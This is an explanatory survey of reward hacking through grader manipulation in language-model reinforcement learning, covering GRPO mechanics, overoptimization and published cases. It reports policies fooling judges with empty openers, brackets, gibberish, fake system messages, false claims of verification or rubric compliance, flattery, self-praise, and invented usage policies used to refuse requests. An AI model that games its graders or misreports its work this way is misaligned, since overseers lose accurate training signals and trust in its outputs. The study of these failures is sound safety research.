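# When a trained model learns to persuade or instruct its own grader

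## How a model's judgement becomes a training reward

Grader manipulation can arise when one language model learns from scores that another model gives its answers. The model being trained learns to write text that raises its score without improving the work, such as praise for its own answer, a false claim that it has checked the result, or an instruction to the grading model. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its training reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to measure.

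Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, which does not need text to copy. The model, called the *policy* during this training, writes its own answer to a prompt, and a grader gives the answer a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The reward is the only information about an answer's quality that these adjustments use, so an error that the grader makes consistently becomes part of what the policy learns.

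### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A short program can score some tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on mathematics by comparing its final answer, given in a fixed format, with the known solution, and on programming by running its code against test cases. They did not use neural graders for this part of the training because they had seen models in training exploit them in large-scale runs. Most requests cannot be scored by such rules. No short program can tell a good letter of condolence from a poor one, and even in mathematics a rule can miss a correct answer because of its wording. In these cases developers use a model as the grader.

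A *reward model* is a language model whose output layer has been changed to return one number instead of text. To produce its training data, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then pushes the preferred answer's number above the other's. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 such pairs, labelled by a language model. A reward model outputs only the number, without reasons, and it can't be given written instructions about what to disregard.

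*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a *large language model (LLM) judge* as a function of the samples to evaluate and a context that may include instructions, criteria and examples. The judge can assess one answer, compare two or rank a longer list. It produces text, so its verdict has to be converted to a number for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), judges scored answers from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that gives a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 yields a reward of 7.4.

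A *verifier* is often a language model too, but its task is narrower than a judge's. It checks whether an answer matches a known correct answer or meets a stated criterion, and it usually returns 1 or 0. In many cases, its prompt includes the correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy on mathematics problems against seven verifiers, ranging from half a billion to 35 billion parameters.

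Judges and verifiers can also work from a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that the grader checks one by one. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The rubric makes the grader's task more definite, but a model still reads the answer and judges each criterion.

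### From scores to updates

Much of the recent evidence on grader manipulation comes from one training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the grader scores every answer in this group. GRPO then reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average and suppresses those that scored below it. The strength of the push on an answer is its *advantage*:

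$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not separate the part of the answer that earned the reward from the rest. A sentence of self-praise attached to a good solution becomes more likely along with the solution.

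Suppose that the policy answers a hard problem eight times and the grader accepts one answer, giving it 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. On an easier problem the grader accepts six of the eight. The mean is now 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and each accepted answer gets only about 0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Some programs use the sample version, which turns 2.65 into 2.47.)

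| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Multiplier on the prompt's whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column comes from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The paper proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is also the multiplier on the prompt's total update. An evenly split group therefore moves the policy most, and a unanimous group does not move it at all. Hard prompts do not dominate training, but each of their few successful answers gets a strong push. When only one answer out of eight succeeds, that answer gets the entire upward push, whereas six accepted answers would share it.

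This matters for manipulation because a grader can accept an answer for a bad reason. Suppose the policy never solves a problem, but one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the grader accept it anyway. About 124 of every 125 groups of eight answers then contain only failures and provide no training signal. The remaining group contains one rewarded answer, the exploit, with an advantage of 2.65, so the exploit is the only answer to this problem that training reinforces. *Kevin* (2025), a report on training models to write code for graphics processors, describes the same effect with a different hack. A small model that could not write correct code copied the reference implementation, and those copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward.

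Measured acceptance rates give a milder contrast than the worked example. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the vulnerable verifiers at first accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard set as on the easy set. The effect does not depend entirely on the division in the formula. Without it, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the accepted answers in the two examples get 0.875 and 0.25. The ratio is still large, at 3.5 instead of about 4.6.

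When graders give finer scores, the division in GRPO can magnify small differences. If eight answers score between 7.0 and 7.2, the gaps between them count as much as they would if the same pattern were spread between 2 and 9. Among answers of nearly equal quality, wording that changes the judge's score by a tenth of a point can determine which ones training reinforces.

### Overoptimization

The worry that a policy might raise its grader's score without improving is older than GRPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of this problem in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train much smaller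 reward models, the proxies, then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

Simple curves fit the fall in gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which measures how far training has shifted the distribution of answers. When the optimization draws many answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. More comparison data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. A larger policy gained less from the optimization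 but did not overoptimize more.

Until recently, it was unclear how much optimization a given amount of data could support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The room for safe optimization therefore grows very slowly with data, because each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a fixed amount to the divergence that the reward model can support.

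Liu and colleagues found Gao's pattern again with LLM judges that score without reasoning first. With judges that reason before scoring, the gold-standard judge's score stayed high too, but the trained policies got that score by inventing usage policies and refusing requests under them. This case shows that the gold score counts as the truth only because the experimenters define it that way. A policy may find text that inflates it too. The curves also don't show what the policy wrote as the gold score fell, which could have been padding, nonsense, or an argument aimed at the grader.

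### The answer is part of the grader's input

A grader has to read an answer to score it, so the policy writes part of its own grader's prompt. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the model graders in a fine-tuning service that the company is now phasing out, describes how this works. The developer writes a prompt for the grader and leaves a gap in it, which the software fills during training with whatever the policy has just written. In the guide's example, one message contains the grading instructions, and the next contains the correct answer and the policy's output.

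A program that grades by comparing two strings checks only whether they match. If the policy adds a sentence saying that its result is correct, the match fails. But a language model can interpret that sentence. It can weigh reasons and follow instructions, and these abilities make it useful for grading open-ended work. An answer can therefore influence the grade as evidence (the work itself), argument (reasons to give the work a high mark) or instruction (a statement of what mark to give). The developer wants only the evidence to count, but all three reach the model in the same text.

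*Grader manipulation* is reward hacking through the text the grader reads, without changing the grader's code or weights. The known cases fall into four kinds.

Appeals make an answer more agreeable without making it better. They include flattery of the reader, praise of the answer itself, and polish. Polish is harder to classify because clear layout is a merit in an essay. It becomes an appeal when it changes the score for something it doesn't affect, such as factual accuracy. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy whose headings, bullet points and bold type led its grader, GPT-4o, to mark wrong factual answers as correct.

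*False verification claims* are untrue statements that the work was checked, is correct or complies with a rule. Several of the fourteen families of text that Lyu and colleagues study are of this kind: a bare assertion of correctness, the same assertion with a claim to special authority, or a promise of a proof that never appears. An honest report of a check can look identical, so the grader has to redo the check to tell them apart.

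An *embedded directive* is text that gives the grader an instruction or imitates part of its prompt. It may look like a notice from the system's operator or like the closing verdict the grader would write. A fake verdict comes close to being a false verification claim.

The last kind consists of strings that can earn a reward from some graders for no apparent reason, such as a lone punctuation mark, random characters, or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. This is persuasion only in a loose sense, but the training mechanism and the damage are the same.

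A coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass, or alters the file that stores its score, is tampering with the grading system rather than persuading the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes exploiting the evaluator from bypassing the environment. The distinction matters in practice because access controls can keep a policy away from test and score files, but the grader still has to read the policy's answer.

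"Persuade" and "instruct" describe a text's effect on the grader's output and don't imply that the policy intends that effect. GRPO raises the probability of outputs that score above their group's average, so a string can become more common in a policy's outputs even if the policy has no representation of a grader. Whether some models do reason about their graders is a separate empirical question.

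### Three grades of evidence

Published results on manipulable graders vary considerably in how much they show about training. The most common kind uses text that people wrote by hand. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven types of persuasive language, inspired by Aristotle, to flawed solutions without changing their content. Judges often gave the embellished versions higher scores, and every judge tested was vulnerable to some degree. Such a result shows a weakness in the grader, but not whether a policy would ever write such text during training, which it must do before the reward can reinforce it.

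Stronger evidence comes from models deliberately trained to attack graders. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained attackers whose unreadable output a leading reward model scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts at least 97% of the time. This shows that reinforcement learning can find such text using only the score. But the attackers' words passed through a scrambling step that ordinary training does not include, so the result is only weak evidence of what an ordinary run would produce.

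Only text that arises as a by-product of ordinary training shows the phenomenon itself. In these cases, researchers try to improve a model using a grader they consider adequate, and discover afterwards that the model has learned to influence the grader. The study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began after a model in training collapsed into producing empty openings such as "Thought process:". The invented usage policies that Liu and colleagues report are another example, since nobody trained the models to deceive, and the judge's prompt even contained a rule against such output.

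Su's case is perhaps the clearest, because the project aimed to teach models to abstain from unanswerable questions. At the end of one of the sixteen training runs, the judge marked 31.3% of the policy's answers to a held-out set of factual questions as correct, though only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The other fifteen runs showed nothing similar. People write up accidents like this because they happened, so a collection of such reports can establish that ordinary training produces manipulation, but not how often.

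Some experiments fall between these grades. Lyu and colleagues ran standard GRPO against existing verifiers without building in a flaw, but they first added the manipulative strings to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original policy hardly ever produced them. Their runs are good evidence of which strings spread once a policy writes them, but weak evidence of how often a policy would start writing them unaided.

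## What policies write when the grader holds the correct answer

Policies have raised their rewards even under graders that can see the correct answer. Such a grader only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which should leave little room for manipulation, but policies have gained reward with an opening phrase, a single bracket, long strings of random characters, or a tidy layout around a wrong answer.

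### A run that collapsed into opening phrases

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* grew out of an accident during an ordinary training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba's open Qwen family, on 30,000 questions collected from the web. A model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. They used REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Early in the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short.

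Afterwards the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and most of the other answers were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct, although they contained no result to compare with the reference.

To test whether other graders had the same weakness, the researchers tried ten strings on ten existing graders. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The English openers came from the collapsed run, and the researchers chose the rest by hand. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five sets, two general and three mathematical. None of the strings answers any question, so every acceptance is an error. The share of these answers that a grader accepts is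 its *false-positive rate*.

| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
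| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that developers trained specifically to check answers. The others are general-purpose models.

Acceptance rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the string and the question set. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a promise to reason step by step 53.6% of the time but a comma only 0.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the high-school problems in a set called MATH, but on none of the 6,000 questions in a mixed-subject set. General-Verifier accepted the blank space on two thirds of the MATH problems, but a full stop on only 1.3%. A developer who tested only one string on one question set could easily miss the problem in any of these three graders.

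Blocking the known strings would not solve the problem. The researchers searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for entries close in meaning to the English openers and tried six of them on GPT-4o, which accepted them at rates between 5% and 50% on GSM8K.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three widely used rule-based answer checkers reject correct answers in mathematics. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, often because of notation. For example, a checker could reject 45° because the reference answer was π/4. On a set of broader science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

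Huang and colleagues therefore added a model to check only the answers that the program had rejected. This hybrid recovers correct answers in unusual notation, but every empty or meaningless answer also reaches the model, which may accept it.

The hybrid worked well with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as its second stage. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then tried to improve the verifier by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the program had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

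The better verifier gave a worse training run. The reward looked normal for about 450 steps, then jumped. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as a *reference check*, an independent measure of quality that isn't used as a reward. That score and accuracy on the benchmarks both fell steeply towards the end of the run. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6. In the run with the original verifier, the reward and the reference check stayed close together.

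The fine-tuned verifier failed on two more question sets. The reward and the reference check diverged at step 400 on a second mathematics set and at about step 200 on the science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, down from 36.4% before training. A policy trained with the program alone reached 41.4%.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long run of meaningless characters. The policy found both kinds without help. Huang and colleagues then wrote eleven more kinds by hand, including false verification claims, ready-made verdicts and commands that pose as system messages, and tested all thirteen on a range of verifiers.

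The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of these answers on average, compared with 12.3% for the original, but fine-tuning did not make it worse on every type of answer. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5% for imitation system messages and fell from 20.8% to 10.6% for gibberish. The policy learned to write gibberish despite the lower rate.

It is less clear why the original verifier was not exploited. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not capable enough to exploit its flaws. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a policy that already wrote such strings occasionally. That policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three repetitions and the original in one, so the original is harder to exploit but can still be exploited. In their audit, the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, a difference large enough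 to matter even if the policies were equally capable.

Fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question, whereas the original verifier's prompt left it out and had an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. Lyu and colleagues kept each verifier's usual prompt, so their replication does not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

### Verifiers that reason and verifiers that only decide

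Both versions of that verifier are *generative*, meaning they write out some reasoning before the verdict. A *discriminative* verifier returns the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested two discriminative xVerify models, which accepted only 0.1% and 0.4% of the answers in the thirteen families. They also trained a policy against the larger model. At the reported checkpoints, up to step 550, the reward and the reference check never differed by more than 0.004, and the policy's score on a set of competition problems rose from 6.9 to 21.7.

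Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for this robustness. One is that a generative verifier's reasoning gives manipulative text something to steer. The other is that training on right-or-wrong decisions teaches a model to ignore surface features. The results in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* count against the idea that leaving out the reasoning is enough. Most of the general-purpose judges in the table above answered only yes or no, and the LLaMA3 models still accepted about four in five empty answers. Multi-sub RM also answers yes or no, but it had learned to do so from 160,000 labelled examples, and its average rate was 1.1%. Training on verdicts therefore looks more important than the lack of written reasoning, though this comparison covers few models and nobody designed it to test the point. (The same paper brought the rate close to zero by adding truncated answers to the training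 data, a repair that belongs with the other ways of hardening a grader.)

Robust verifiers can be too strict. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers across several subjects. Specialised verifiers were the most accurate but rejected some correct answers. General models accepted more of the correct answers, but their accuracy was less stable. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the larger xVerify model recovered 78% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, and the generative General-Verifier recovered 86%.

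General-Verifier also shows that a verifier can do badly on hand-written tests without being exploited in training. It accepted 18% of gibberish answers and 22% of answers that opened with a claim of authority, yet Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they trained policies against it on all three question sets. It accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned verifier, which a policy did exploit with gibberish. The policies trained against General-Verifier may not have written the text that triggers its flaws, and a later section shows how developers can estimate in advance how likely a policy is to write such text.

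### Why a grader accepts an empty answer

The best-known explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example in which Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The reference answer is 71, and the policy's whole answer is the word "Solution". A judge that works out 71 has a result that matches the reference, and it may then credit the policy for an answer the judge produced.

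The first version of *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, from July 2025, reported that the largest judges sometimes did this. The current version reports the behaviour in Claude 4 and rarely in other models, and offers it only as a hypothesis about why false positives increase with model size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate doesn't rise steadily with size. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

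One test supports the hypothesis. The researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, so that the judge could not solve the problem itself. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must account for most of the errors there.

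A second experiment is also consistent with this. The researchers asked four judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts, which should have made the judges more careful. The table gives the average false-positive rates without and with this procedure. AIME, the hardest of the three sets, comes from an olympiad-level competition.

| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
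|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

When the judges reasoned step by step, each accepted fewer empty answers as the problems became harder. Self-solving would produce this pattern, because a judge can only credit the policy with a solution the judge itself finds. But this evidence is indirect. The paper does not report whether each judge accepted empty answers mainly on the problems it could solve, which would be a direct test.

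Self-solving cannot be the whole explanation. LLaMA3-70B, judging without step-by-step reasoning, accepted empty answers on 89% of the AIME problems, a higher rate than on grade-school arithmetic. It is very unlikely to have solved that many olympiad-level problems without writing anything down. Self-solving also doesn't explain why the choice of string matters so much, since a judge that ignores the policy's answer should accept a comma as often as an opening phrase.

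Lyu and colleagues found an even clearer counterexample in a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Although its prompt left out the question, it accepted a lone opening bracket on 84.7% of problems, but the opener "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Under the same prompt, another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems, so only some newer models still have the weakness.

The fine-tuned verifier's written reasoning suggests how a bracket can succeed. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single opening bracket. The verifier filled in the rest from the reference, treated the answer as {0.3}, a set containing one number, and judged that set equivalent to the number itself. The same mistake could explain why Qwen3.6 accepts a bracket and little else, although Lyu and colleagues did not test this. When the answer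 was gibberish, the verifier began to copy out the string, stopped, and marked the two answers equivalent without comparing them.

The judge's prompt may matter as much as the model. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* but only 1.2% of the manipulative answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The two studies used different strings and problems, but they also gave the judge different instructions. Huang and colleagues left out the question, let the model reason, and told it to reject nonsense. A judge's false-positive rate therefore applies only to the prompt it was measured with, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

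### A wrong answer in a convincing layout

The policy in *When the Judge Gets Played* gave full answers instead of empty ones. Su trained four models on four mixtures of rewards, for sixteen runs in total, and the run that went wrong trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, using a long prompt with many worked examples and special rules. The same judge scored the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su kept out of training.

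For about 400 steps nothing unusual happened. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers marked correct on the training curves rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. The 31.3% given earlier comes from a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, which Su used for the later tests. The post does not explain why that figure is so far below the 95% on the SimpleQA training curve, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

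Su first checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words, which produced the 6.7% figure. GPT-4o marked 47 of the 150 answers as correct, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference. Word matching misses correct answers that are worded differently. But in the other runs for which Su gives figures, the judge's score was no higher than the matching score, so a strict matching rule cannot explain the gap.

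Su then had the judge grade the same answers five more times to test whether its grading was erratic. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. Averaging repeated grades would not have revealed the problem, because the judge made the same mistakes each time.

The policy's answers were longer than those of the other runs and laid out differently. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, against at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a "Key context" section with invented material, against at most 13%. To test whether the layout was raising scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and structure to several models' answers without changing their content, and regraded them. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The exploiting policy gained nothing from GPT-5's reformatting,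 and on HotpotQA it lost about five points. Su concludes that the policy's layout was already close to the one the judge scores highest.

This third test is less conclusive than the other two. GPT-4o's reformatting raised the exploiting policy's SimpleQA score by ten points, which does not fit the idea that its layout was already the best available. The reformatting models may also have corrected some wrong answers, and Su does not report how many of the new versions contained the reference answer. Even if all of the gain came from layout, reformatting brought the untrained model only to 20%, well short of 31.3%. The invented context may account for some of the remaining gap, because false background gives the judge a reason to believe the answer.

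The model started writing the headings and invented sections during training, and Su applied the reformatting only afterwards, as a test. The same model did not develop this style in its three runs on other reward mixtures.

Su then replaced the judge's prompt with five lines that ask only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem in many later runs. The shorter prompt may well be the reason, but the evidence is weak because Su also removed the randomness from the judge's output and the problem was already rare. If each run under the old judge had a one-in-sixteen chance of going wrong, twenty more runs would all avoid the problem more than a quarter of the time. Bringing that probability below 5% would take 47 runs, and Su does not say in the post how many there were.

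## What policies write when the grader judges open-ended answers

When a task has no correct answer to compare with, the grader must judge whether an essay is moving or an explanation is complete, and a policy can influence that judgment without improving its work. Policies have learned to compliment the user, praise their own answers and claim to have met criteria they ignored. In the most elaborate case, they made up a rule that excused them from the task.

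### Reassurance and flattery

One of the earliest reports is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful text. Given a written principle and two answers to a hostile or dangerous prompt, a language model chose the less harmful answer. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to grade the policy.

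Policies trained for too long became harsh with users, or attached stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts. When a prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then added that the user was valued and worthy exactly as they were. A single such reassurance is harmless, but the policy repeated it as a formula regardless of the prompt. The paper gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how much reward the formula earned.

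Bai and colleagues also had the labelling model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually committed it to one answer, so it assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which overstated how reliable its judgements were. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the results.

The best-known case of learned flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw three days after the release was complete. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes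 that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the week of the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

The new model did well on OpenAI's test sets before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers.

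This is a borderline case of grader manipulation because the approval came from users, and OpenAI does not explain how it turned their ratings into a reward. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made together and reports no separate test of each. Still, the case shows that flattery can persist through a large company's training and testing when approval is part of the reward.

Research runs with model judges have produced similar behavior on a smaller scale. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes policies that learned to write the next turn of a conversation, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge. They became excessively polite, kept reaffirming details from the conversation and wrote implausibly long turns. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses so that the judge might approve one. The researchers blocked the simpler tricks with filters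 and added a reward based on length, but that reward led to new tricks.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest Qwen policy began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" and a phrase announcing a disclosure, then changed direction with "However". Many of these answers were truthful. The policy had apparently found an opening that earned a high reward whatever followed it. A reader can notice this habit only by reading many answers together.

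### Praise for the answer itself

Policies can exploit rubrics too, although a rubric should leave less room to charm the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative, social and other open-ended tasks with more than 10,000 rubrics. In the early stages, which covered only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and reward spikes made further training useless.

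The researchers examined the answers with unusually high rewards and sorted them by pattern. Two habits stood out: the policy opened by complimenting the user on the question, and it praised its own answer. The researchers then built a filter, covered in a later section, whose instructions include examples of the self-praise. Much of it looks like an editor's note, such as a remark in parentheses that the response is high quality or a footnote that it follows the latest guidelines.

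Some of the rubrics may have encouraged this. Under one, the grader scores how well an answer connects with the user, how much insight it offers and how skilfully it is written. The grader can't determine such a score by checking facts, so a favourable description of the answer can influence it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues do not report how often the habits appeared or how much they raised the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar observation by He and colleagues, whose policies wrote long self-evaluations that fooled rubric graders.

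*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a set of science questions whose rubrics were more factual. A typical criterion requires the answer to state that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read the answer and all the criteria, then marked each criterion true or false without explanation.

In the run that went wrong, the policy was first trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was prompted to maximise the score without mentioning it. The policy was then trained with GRPO. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers because they referred to the rubric or contained assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. These assurances are false verification claims when the promised content is missing.

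One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The policy wrote that the derivation had already been given, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that the answer met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks. Another policy's answer to the same prompt contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A script that checked the quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of this drop, so the judge could detect most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

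The drop is only a rough measure of the damage, because the stricter grading may also have removed some deserved credit. The comparison policy's score hardly moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but only 1.7% of its answers were flagged and regraded, so that run does not rule this out. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer by a similarly strict procedure and gave policies trained with the faulty recipe scores of 0.682 and 0.815. Either those policies manipulated the judge less, or GPT-4o-mini was more lenient.

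The false claims also weakened the training signal. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so on those prompts a real derivation could no longer earn a higher rubric score than a claimed one.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of compliance, which the policy copied and training then amplified. In a separate run, they removed the instruction to maximise the score and asked the larger model for a complete answer. The policy instead learned to write outlines with instructions on what to explain, but no explanations. One outline, on why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, earned 30 points out of 30 with instructions to include a quantitative example and discuss performance, but it did neither. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as outlines, and regrading reduced the average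 score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule also flags some legitimate advice, so 42.6% may be too high.

Changing the larger model's instructions therefore changed the form of the manipulation but did not stop it. Both forms exploit the same weakness, which is that the judge treated a mention of a topic as evidence that the answer covered it.

### An experiment with reasoning judges

An obvious countermeasure is to have the judge reason before it scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with an experiment modelled on Gao's overoptimization work. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to prompts from a public collection. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

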